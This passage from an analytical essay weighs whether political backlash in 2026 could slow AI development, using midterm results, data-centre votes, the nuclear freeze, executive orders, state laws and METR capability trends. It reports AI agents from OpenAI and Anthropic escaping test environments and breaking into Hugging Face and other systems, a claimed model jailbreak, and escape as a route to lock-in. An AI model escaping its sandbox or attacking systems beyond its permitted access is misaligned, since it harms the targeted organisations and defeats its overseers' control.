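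These results also help explain why Elmore and McGuire disagreed about how highly Americans rank AI. Hashim and colleagues note that in a New York Times/Siena poll of battleground states, AI ranked ahead of crime, gun policies and racism even though less than 1 percent of voters named it as their first choice.

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that even 3 percent naming data centres is remarkable, because nobody would have done so in 2024. Brad Carson, who leads a network of political groups that support AI safety rules, says campaigns win by adding up small blocs of voters who feel strongly about an issue. But if 1 percent of voters would otherwise split evenly between two candidates and instead all choose the one who is tougher on AI, the margin moves by only one point. That would decide a very close race but not one like the 2026 Senate race in Ohio, where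 the margin was about five points.

### Votes against data centres

Local ballots produced the clearest results of the night, with voters favouring limits on data centres in 40 of 41 contests (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures that limited or opposed construction, including five full bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 that would have helped construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement that also covered other large projects. In Lundry's slightly wider count of that day's measures, the restrictive side won 46 of 47, with 73 percent of about 260,000 votes.

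Those votes were well under 1 percent of all votes Americans cast that day, and 21 of Lundry's 47 measures were in Ohio. But in the CBS exit poll, 76 percent of voters nationwide opposed a data centre in their own community, so the result can't be dismissed as the view of a few unusual towns.

People can oppose a nearby data centre without wanting to slow AI. In a Stockton University poll, people in New Jersey split evenly, 40 percent to 40 percent, on data centres in the country as a whole, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent in their own town. If people mainly objected to AI, distance would hardly matter. Similarly, most MAGA supporters in the CNBC poll wanted AI development to continue, but only 29 percent would support a data centre within ten miles of home.

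When TrueDot asked what worried voters about data centres, 23 percent chose higher electricity bills and 15 percent chose harm from AI. Lundry therefore considers the votes a protest about the cost of living, directed at data centres because people could see and reject them. Residents of Wilmington, Ohio, overturned four rezonings by about 80 percent even though the developer's deal had reportedly fallen through months earlier. But Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said in a Newsweek webinar that wider anxieties about AI influenced how people saw the buildings. Both accounts could be partly right.

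The votes may slow AI anyway. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors the morning after the votes to expect temporary moratoria that could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in American data centre capacity. Campaigners who want less computing power for AI could ally with people who only want cheaper electricity, much as Berkeley's diners helped to weaken the cigarette companies. Such an alliance might not last if a developer offered to pay everyone's electricity bills. A company that is refused permission in one town can also try another state or country.

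### How often majorities get their way

Majority support for a policy is a weak guide to whether a government will adopt it. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy proposals that American pollsters asked about between 1981 and 2002. They reported in 2014 that when a narrow majority of the public wanted a change, the government made it within four years about 30 percent of the time. When 80 percent wanted a change, the government made it only about 43 percent of the time.

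Gilens and Page attributed much of this to wealth. The government adopted 18 percent of proposed changes when one in five affluent Americans supported them and 45 percent when four in five did. Critics replied that rich and middle-income Americans agree on about nine proposals in ten, and that when they disagree, the rich win only slightly more than half the time. This dispute does not affect the more basic finding that even popular proposals for change usually fail.

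*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, 2012) examined 39 policies in each American state. A state's policy matched what most of its residents wanted only about half the time. Still, states with more support for a policy were more likely to have it, and policy matched majority opinion more often on issues that received more attention.

The sociologist Paul Burstein reached a more optimistic conclusion in a 2003 review of earlier research. Public opinion had some effect on policy in about three-quarters of the cases tested and a substantial effect in at least a third, and its influence was greater on salient issues. Three years later, Burstein argued that such estimates were too high because researchers mostly study issues that the public already cares about. Legislators have no public opinion to follow on the many bills that most voters have never heard of.

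Gilens and Page's figures are the closest this research comes to the base rate that the strong claim lacks, because they did not choose proposals for their success. On those figures, a specific AI proposal with as much support as AP-NORC found for the view that AI is moving too fast would have about a one in three chance of becoming policy within four years. The chance is probably lower for a halt to AI development, since many of the 1,779 proposals were modest and few threatened an industry of comparable size. The majority who say AI is moving too fast also have not agreed on what to do about it.

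### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 the researcher Randall Forsberg drafted an appeal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The campaign for this "freeze" grew into one of the largest protest movements in American history. On 12 June 1982, between 750,000 and a million people demonstrated in New York. That autumn the freeze won in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot, and around 70 percent of Americans supported it in polls.

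The nuclear freeze never happened. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 in August 1982, then passed a weakened, non-binding one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. The Senate rejected a freeze that October, and in November the United States began deploying new missiles in Western Europe. A year later President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it.

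Much of the public support for a nuclear freeze was conditional. It fell sharply when pollsters suggested that the Soviet Union might cheat or come out ahead, and many people who wanted a freeze also trusted Reagan to bargain from strength. Like voters today who think AI is moving too fast, they could hold that opinion without basing their vote for president on it.

Defenders of the campaign reply that it changed Reagan's policy even though it lost. Wittner, who credits protest with the 1963 test ban, and the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf both make this case. In April 1982, with the movement near its peak, Reagan began to say that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In May he proposed talks on reducing long-range weapons. Robert McFarlane, later his national security adviser, recalled that officials saw the movement as a threat to congressional support for new weapons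 and to Reagan's re-election. In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished a class of missiles, including those the United States had deployed in 1983.

The timing supports much of this reply. The campaign probably made Reagan open talks sooner and speak more carefully, which is the second level on the four-level scale. The 1987 treaty is harder to credit to the campaign, because by then the movement had faded and Gorbachev had come to power. Reagan had also disliked nuclear weapons for years. Protest may have kept negotiations going until Gorbachev, a willing partner, took office, but campaigners could not have planned for him.

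The nuclear freeze had a clearer mandate than slowing AI has now. Voters in nine states endorsed a halt by both superpowers, whereas voters in November 2026 mostly decided where companies could build. If the freeze votes produced no binding rule for five years, and then one narrower than a freeze, the 2026 votes are a poor reason to expect a quick halt to AI development.

### Parties and political money

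Major US laws usually need votes from both parties, so a public majority is more useful when it includes both parties' voters. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue yet. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23 percent chose the Democrats, 21 percent chose the Republicans, and 39 percent trusted neither.

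Politicians have begun to divide over data centres. Newsweek scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that the parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. But on data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Voters are less divided. In the CBS exit poll, 62 percent of Republicans and 87 percent of Democrats opposed a data centre in their community.

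If limits on AI came to look like part of a Democratic campaign against data centres, Republicans might oppose them out of party loyalty. An alarming event could then push the parties in opposite directions, as mass shootings do on guns. Democrats may also disagree among themselves. Irwin, Hashim and Ford note in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (2026) that the party won with many different kinds of candidate and little consensus on AI.

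Companies and campaigners have funded opposing super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on American elections. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 cycle, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light national rules that override state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic.

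Their most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores narrowly lost to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law and supports a moratorium on data centres (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). The industry's network therefore defeated its target but did not get a friendlier candidate. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which supports AI regulation, told Axios that the attacks had lifted Bores from single digits in the polls. But it is impossible to say how much of his rise was backlash, because nearly twice as much was spent for him as against him.

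In the general election, two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline", won. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together, a group that supports candidates who favour AI and data centre rules, won all six races in which it spent. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans were AI boosters.

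None of this proves that voters punished candidates for supporting AI. Republicans lost almost everywhere that year for many reasons, and the figure of 13 boosters means little without knowing what share of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. Reason reports that Democrats who focused their advertising on data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't, although they may have been running in harder races.

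The results show that the industry's money could not save a candidate in a bad year. The money could still affect legislation in Congress, where a legislator may drop a bill to avoid becoming the next target, and election results would not reveal that. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

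## What governments did after the AI alarms of 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 the US government has twice imposed binding rules on the developers of the most advanced AI models. One was a set of reporting requirements that lasted just under 15 months. The other was an order that led one company to switch off two models, and it lasted 18 days. Neither limited the training of new models. Some American states and the European Union have passed rules that look likely to last longer, but those rules deal mostly with disclosure, testing and sales.

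### The window after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. It said that governments should impose a moratorium if companies did not agree to pause quickly. No major developer paused, and no government forced one to.

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make companies report any training run above 10²⁶ computing operations and share the results of their safety tests. No known model had needed that much computing at the time. The government also set up an AI Safety Institute to examine new models. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could do this alone because Biden had issued it without Congress.

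Seven weeks before the revocation, Leicht (2024) judged in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the political opportunity ChatGPT created had been too small for the policies campaigners tried to pass. California's SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, had failed. Biden's order was in danger. The European Union had passed its AI Act, but the law was unpopular in the member states that mattered most for AI, and France was working against it. Britain was the exception, since its new Labour government had mostly kept its Conservative predecessor's commitments.

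Leicht blames much of this on trying to regulate systems that did not exist yet. Such rules immediately burden companies with paperwork and delay, while nobody's life visibly improves. Campaigners also had to describe the dangers vividly to get attention. Some officials came to believe that AI would soon help people make pathogens, and when early tests found little sign of that, the people who had warned them lost credibility. The fight over SB 1047 also brought together opponents who had not worked together before. Leicht thinks campaigners should have put more effort into bodies such as the AI Safety Institutes, which met little resistance and built up expertise for the next alarm.

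Events since then support Leicht on the institutes. The American one outlasted Biden's order under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and was testing models under voluntary agreements when the next alarm came. He was too pessimistic about California, where he expected the opponents of SB 1047 to be more effective the next time. A year after vetoing that bill, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. Leicht also concedes that his advice assumes AI will become dangerous gradually, with warnings along the way. Someone who expected a sudden jump would have been right to push as hard as possible in 2023.

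### From Mythos to a voluntary review

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Although no government had told it to hold the model back, the company at first gave access only to a small group of organisations that run critical infrastructure. These organisations reportedly used the model to find thousands of flaws.

Until then, the Trump administration had tried to remove obstacles to AI, including state laws. Officials now drafted an order that would let the government examine the most capable models for 90 days before release. On 21 May, Trump postponed signing it because he did not want to hinder America's lead. He signed a shorter version on 2 June. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the only substantive change was the reduction from 90 days to 30.

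The order directed security agencies to develop a secret test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and to decide which models were capable enough to be covered. Developers of those models may choose to give the government early access. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that some people in the discussions wanted a mandatory review, but David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, secured the shorter period and the voluntary terms. He also pushed for a sentence saying that the review provisions do not authorise compulsory licensing.

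Commentators disagreed about how much the executive order changed policy. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes it as a sharp break with earlier policy. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) calls it a small but meaningful shift and "far from an AI regulatory U-turn". The second view fits the order's text better, since a company could ignore the review without breaking any rule. The agencies were also short of staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation had 20 to 30 full-time employees, and the main civilian cybersecurity agency had shrunk from 3,400 people to 2,200.

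Still, officials changed their position within about two months of an alarm in which nobody had died. The German Marshall Fund names two causes, Mythos and the coming midterm elections. Voters disliked AI, and a faction of his own supporters around Steve Bannon was urging Trump to vet new models. It is hard to say which mattered more. Mythos explains why the order was about cybersecurity, and the elections help explain why the White House wanted to be seen acting.

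### The directive that took two models offline

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most powerful public model and a limited version of Mythos 5, which the company was still restricting. The next day a well-known figure claimed on X to have jailbroken Fable, meaning to have got round its safety controls. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. By that night the company had switched both off for everyone.

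Anthropic shut the models down worldwide because the export-control order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Stanciuc explains that the company served all its customers through one shared cloud service and had no practical way to sort them by nationality. By several accounts, the order was the first by any government to apply export controls to particular AI models, and not just to the chips that run them.

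Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the directive did not specify the security concern, and the company called the affair a misunderstanding. But Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it used a fair and transparent process set out in law. The administration lifted the restrictions by 30 June.

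Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, suspected that the administration was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. He wrote in *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that its first priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". If so, the directive is better evidence that the government was ready to punish one company than that it was ready to restrain AI. The jailbreak is a more ordinary explanation, but both could be true, because a government may react faster to a real problem at a firm it dislikes.

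This directive and an order promising voluntary cooperation came only ten days apart. The administration evidently objected to standing rules more than to using its power. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Politico report that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now thought his improvised crackdown was worse than anything Biden had proposed. Companies that fear sudden orders have a reason to accept a law that makes regulation more predictable, though they may prefer a weak one.

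### The appeal for a slower pace

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same month, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace AI development. By August the White House had drafted an order to create a body through which the leading developers would regulate themselves, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In early September, an Anthropic researcher resigned, and a post by a former Anthropic researcher warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade spread widely.

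Amodei's essay on slowing the pace appeared on 12 September. He wanted the United States and China to agree on a "speed limit", and at the very least to promise not to develop biological weapons with AI. He asked Washington for an antitrust exemption so that competitors could coordinate on safety. He promised that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said the same day they agreed with his concerns. Altman added that he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 for safety reasons.

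Trump rejected the idea the next day. He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but said that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen, and that whoever won the AI race would win altogether. A day later he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

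Sacks wrote that if the companies' unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, they should do so and "stop pretending" they needed "anyone else's permission". He suspected that they also feared lawsuits over cyberattacks. Each company could indeed slow its own work without a new law, but competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, which is why Amodei had asked for the exemption. Sacks's answer left the companies in the position of Grace's two players, each of whom should hold back only if the other does.

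Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, points out that the companies behind the appeal build most of the American models competing with China's. In the ozone case, the American government pressed for controls and the largest American producer came to support them. With AI, producers asked for restraint and the government refused, so industry resistance cannot be the only thing keeping AI policy from changing. But the appeal was modest, and firms that support a mild slowdown might still fight a strict one.

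### What Washington and Beijing agreed

China's government was no keener. On 14 September a Foreign Ministry spokesman called the American discussion "fear-mongering". *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that many in China saw the appeal as a way for American companies to protect a shrinking lead. Amodei had given them grounds for suspicion, because he wanted both a joint speed limit and for the United States to keep withholding advanced chips from China. An adviser Forlini interviewed expected the two presidents to discuss safety but thought an agreement was "a long way" off.

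Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. On 26 September the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The Associated Press found no major breakthrough in the summit as a whole (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The two governments used different names for the subject, with the White House text referring to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese text to AI (as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

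By 17 November the next round of US-China AI talks, due that month, had not taken place. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted a channel through which each side could promptly warn the other about serious incidents. But neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

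A modest start can still lead to a treaty, as the Vienna Convention on ozone showed. But the governments at Vienna also set a date for reaching a binding agreement, which Trump and Xi did not do. The appeal may not deserve credit even for this modest start, since the summit was already scheduled and Xi reportedly wanted a serious conversation about the safety of advanced models.

Three days after the announcement, the White House unveiled another executive order and an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice-president praised working with the industry instead of regulating it at the unveiling. The timing suggests that the summer's incidents or the appeal had created pressure to respond, and the administration again chose to cooperate with companies rather than compel them.

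### Congress before and after the election

In September, Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating a safety bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and Senate majority leader John Thune. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cited people familiar with the talks, who said the researcher's resignation was the senators' main motive. Five days later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a legislature without a consensus and a president who still opposed regulation.

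Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, then proposed requiring a "kill switch" for AI that companies, not the government, would control. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that anything larger would be impossible before the midterms and probably in the weeks after them. By the end of the month, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026), the only step Congress could plausibly take before the midterms was a weak measure on electricity costs.

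The election made a strong AI bill more likely. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Hashim expects Congress to pass one in the first few months of the year. He thinks it will set tough safety standards and require testing and government approval for the most powerful models. That would go further than the FRONTIER Act, an existing bipartisan House bill. On the morning after the vote, Democrats looked likely to hold up to 261 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills need in the Senate.

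Trump can veto whatever Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. On the projected seat counts, Democrats voting together would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a bill instead, because he hates losing and AI companies have begun to soften their opposition. By contrast, Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to favour a light law. Trump's conduct in 2026 supports Londono's view, since he twice chose voluntary terms when his officials could have offered him binding ones.

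Democrats also disagree about what they want. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, on the left of the party, would curb the development of superintelligence and stop new data centres, while the moderate Scott Peters calls the debate so far populist and short on facts. In *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, Bracy (2026) expects the firmest early change to be in oversight, because committee chairs can issue subpoenas and summon executives without the president's agreement. Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, fears the party will give way. In *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures* (Haven, 2026), she recalls that legislators of both parties have repeatedly yielded to the technology industry's money and its warnings about growth and national security.

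Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Some of the fall may reflect investors' fears about taxes or data centre permits rather than safety law. Analysts still expected spending on AI to stay strong in 2027, according to *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026).

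### State laws, a lawsuit and Brussels

The most durable American rules have come from the states. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes the main ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law starts on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has a similar law that starts at the same time. It is the first to require yearly independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

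None of these laws stops a company from training a model, but they do give courts and regulators facts they can use, as the tobacco companies' internal papers did. The laws are also vulnerable to federal opposition. A lawyer quoted by Bracy says that the Trump administration helped defeat AI bills in Utah and Florida in 2025, though he wonders whether it will have the same power after the midterms. One author of Colorado's AI law, Manny Rutinel, won a seat in Congress in November.

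On 16 November, California also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026) reports that OpenAI had called the incident a "warning shot". The state lawsuits against the tobacco industry likewise began with one state, Mississippi, but took years to cost the industry much.

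In Europe, the law that Leicht thought might have little reach now has penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, said the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after agents from both companies escaped their test environments and broke into other systems.

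The Commission may lack authority over the break-ins. They occurred during tests, and some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). If the lawyers are right, the Act has the same gap as the 1963 test ban, which still allowed underground nuclear tests.

### The events on one scale

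The table places each event on the four-level scale. Voluntary arrangements count as the second level because officials have changed their position without binding anyone. Lawsuits and investigations under existing law also count as the second level until a court or regulator orders a change.

| Date | Event | Highest level | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter asks for a six-month pause | 1 | No major developer paused |
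| October 2023 | Biden makes companies report large training runs | 3 | Trump revoked the order after just under 15 months |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts access to Mythos | 1 | A limited version reached the public in June |
| 21 May 2026 | Trump postpones an order on 90-day reviews | 2 | He signed a shorter version 12 days later |
| 2 June 2026 | Order on voluntary 30-day reviews | 2 | Companies may decline to take part |
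| 12 June 2026 | Directive bars foreigners from two models | 3 | The government lifted it within 18 days |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 1 | A lawsuit and European inquiries followed |
| August 2026 | EU enforcement powers take effect | 3 | Four months in force so far |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei calls for a coordinated slowdown | 1 | Trump rejected it the next day |
| September 2026 | Senators negotiate a safety bill | 2 | Congress passed no such law before the election |
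| 26 September 2026 | US and China agree on a dialogue and warning channel | 2 | The next talks were still to come on 17 November |
| 29 September 2026 | White House order and industry accord | 2 | The White House still preferred cooperation to regulation |
| 2026–2027 | Laws in California, New York and Illinois | 3 | California's has lasted 11 months; the others start in January |
| 16 November 2026 | California sues OpenAI | 2 | The case has only just begun |
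| December 2026 | European Commission plans formal investigations | 2 | It could open them this month |

Nothing has reached the fourth level. The directive of 12 June changed what people could use, but only for a couple of weeks.

### Whether the power to stop exists

People who doubt that AI's trajectory is locked in can cite that directive as strong evidence. An administration that wanted faster AI development took a leading company's best models out of use within hours, without a new law or a vote in Congress. The company disagreed but complied. Anyone who claims that governments can no longer control the leading developers has to account for what happened that Friday evening.

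The order worked only because Anthropic had kept the models' weights private. It did not require a worldwide shutdown, which Anthropic chose as the simplest way to comply. This matters little for judging the government's power, since a government that could demand the narrower restriction could presumably have demanded the wider one.

Sceptics reply that the directive concerned who could use two models and whether someone had defeated their safeguards, not slowing AI. Anthropic remained free to train new models, and customers could turn to its competitors. Stopping every company for years would also cost far more money than stopping one for 18 days, and the industry would resist it far harder. When leading developers themselves asked for a coordinated slowdown, the president dismissed it in a day and Congress passed nothing.

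Both sides are right about the facts they stress. The directive is strong evidence that the US government can switch off a privately held model, and weaker evidence that it could halt training. A similar rule might halt training if it barred foreign nationals from working with unreleased models, because a company that employed many of them would struggle to continue. But nobody has tested this, and it would not stop training in China.

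The failed appeal shows that Washington lacked the will in September 2026, which is political lock-in for now, but it gives little evidence of how long that will last. Only 12 weeks have passed since Amodei's essay, and an election took up the first seven. Congress took 17 months to respond to the Exxon Valdez spill. The Congress that meets in January will be a better test. If it also does nothing after a year or two of hearings, the case for lock-in will be much stronger.

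American AI policy has changed direction at least three times since 2023, although both sides tend to assume it has stood still. It moved towards oversight under Biden, away from it in January 2025, and partly back in June 2026. Companies kept training larger models throughout, so another change of policy in Washington, however sudden, would not by itself mean that AI development was about to slow.

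## Whether a reversal would come in time and last

A policy reversal on AI would help only if it came before physical lock-in and then stayed in force. The dates of the three main historical cases give little reason to expect that it would come quickly.

| | Tobacco | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Nuclear testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | Early 1950s, cancer studies | June 1974, Molina and Rowland's paper | March 1954, Castle Bravo |
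| Public alarm | 1953–1954, smoking dips | Mid-1970s, Americans give up aerosol sprays | 1954–1959, fallout in rain and milk |
| First binding rule | 1965, weak American labels | 1978, American spray ban; 1987, treaty | 1963, partial ban |
| Change in the activity | After 1981, total sales fall | 1996, rich countries almost stop production | 1963 in the atmosphere; 1992 for the last American test |
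| From warning to change | About 30 years | About 22 years | 9 years; 38 for all American tests |

These reversals took years, and only the end was sudden. Negotiators settled the 1963 test ban in 12 days, but that was nine years after the Castle Bravo nuclear test. DuPont gave up CFCs nine days after a scientific panel blamed them for the ozone hole, but nearly 14 years after the first warning. Forty-six states settled with the tobacco companies in 1998, more than four decades after studies linked smoking to cancer.

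Partial measures came sooner. The United States banned most CFC sprays after four years, and the superpowers first stopped nuclear testing after less than five. Less than four years have passed since the March 2023 open letter called for a pause on AI, so the response to AI is not unusually slow by this standard. But researchers had warned about AI long before 2023, and counting from an earlier date would make the response look slower.

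### How far AI could advance in the meantime

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after the paper that announced the ozone hole. At McGuire's rate of one doubling about every four months, the capabilities of leading models would double seven times in that period, a 128-fold increase.

The best-known measure of AI progress is the length of task a model can handle. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. In January, METR (2026) found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled every 131 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023. The doubling time was 196 days since 2019 and only 89 days since 2024. At those three rates, the time horizon would grow over 28 months by factors of about 90,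 about 20 and more than 750, respectively.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a time horizon of 320 minutes. Multiplying that by 128 gives about 680 hours, or 17 weeks of full-time work. A model with that time horizon would not be 128 times as intelligent or as dangerous. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are tidier than most real work, and that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task set.

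The doubling time seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A more serious objection is that the trend may not carry over to ordinary research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections from METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's actual horizon and 41 times Google's.

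A constant 33-fold gap would matter less than it seems, because five doublings, or 20 months, would close it. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections implied. If that slower growth continues, AI will gain far less than a factor of 128 in practical research over 28 months.

The best outside evidence about research inside a leading company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further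 acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. Outsiders therefore cannot check the strongest part of the case. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate from the public evidence depends on the method. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give a speed-up of between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times.

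METR's finding changed some forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier, the forecaster among them who expected it soonest had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

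These forecasters' own model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an acceleration by November, which is a reason to doubt their new dates too. But recent forecasting errors have mostly been underestimates of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that only company leaders had generally been too optimistic, and only slightly. Even if Congress responded as quickly as it did to the Exxon Valdez spill, which took 17 months, a law begun today would pass in May 2028, too late if the 2027 forecast is right.

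### Which would come first

In a simple model, the chance that a political reversal comes before physical lock-in depends on the speed of both politics and AI. Suppose the reversal and lock-in are independent and have constant yearly hazards *r* and *h*, where a hazard is the rate at which an event happens if it has not happened already. In any short period, their chances are in the ratio *r* to *h*, so the probability that the reversal comes first is *r*/(*r* + *h*). The values below are invented.

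| Invented example | *r* | *h* | Reversal eventually comes first | Reversal comes first, within five years | Neither within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow approach to lock-in | 0.10 | 0.05 | 67% | 35% | 47% |
| Fast approach to lock-in | 0.10 | 0.30 | 25% | 22% | 14% |

The political hazard is the same in both rows, so two people can agree completely about politics and still disagree about whether a reversal would come in time.

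A constant *r* probably overstates the chance that a reversal comes before lock-in, since laws and treaties take time to prepare. If no reversal is possible for the first two years, the probability in the fourth column must be multiplied by e^(−2*h*), the chance that lock-in has not happened by then. This lowers it from 67 to 60 percent in the slow example and from 25 to 14 percent in the fast one.

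It is also unrealistic to treat the two hazards as independent. More capable AI could cause worse incidents and more job losses, which would raise *r*, but it could also speed up AI research and make escapes harder to contain, which would raise *h*. If both hazards doubled, the odds would stay the same, but both events would tend to happen sooner. If *r* doubled while *h* quadrupled, the chance in the slow example would fall from 67 to 50 percent.

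The same event could also cause both a political reversal and lock-in. An AI system's escape might persuade a government to act, but the government might no longer be able to undo the escape. The prospect of a ban could also hasten lock-in if companies rushed to finish training runs or publish model weights before it took effect, as the superpowers rushed to test nuclear weapons before their 1958 moratorium.

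### What a reversal could undo

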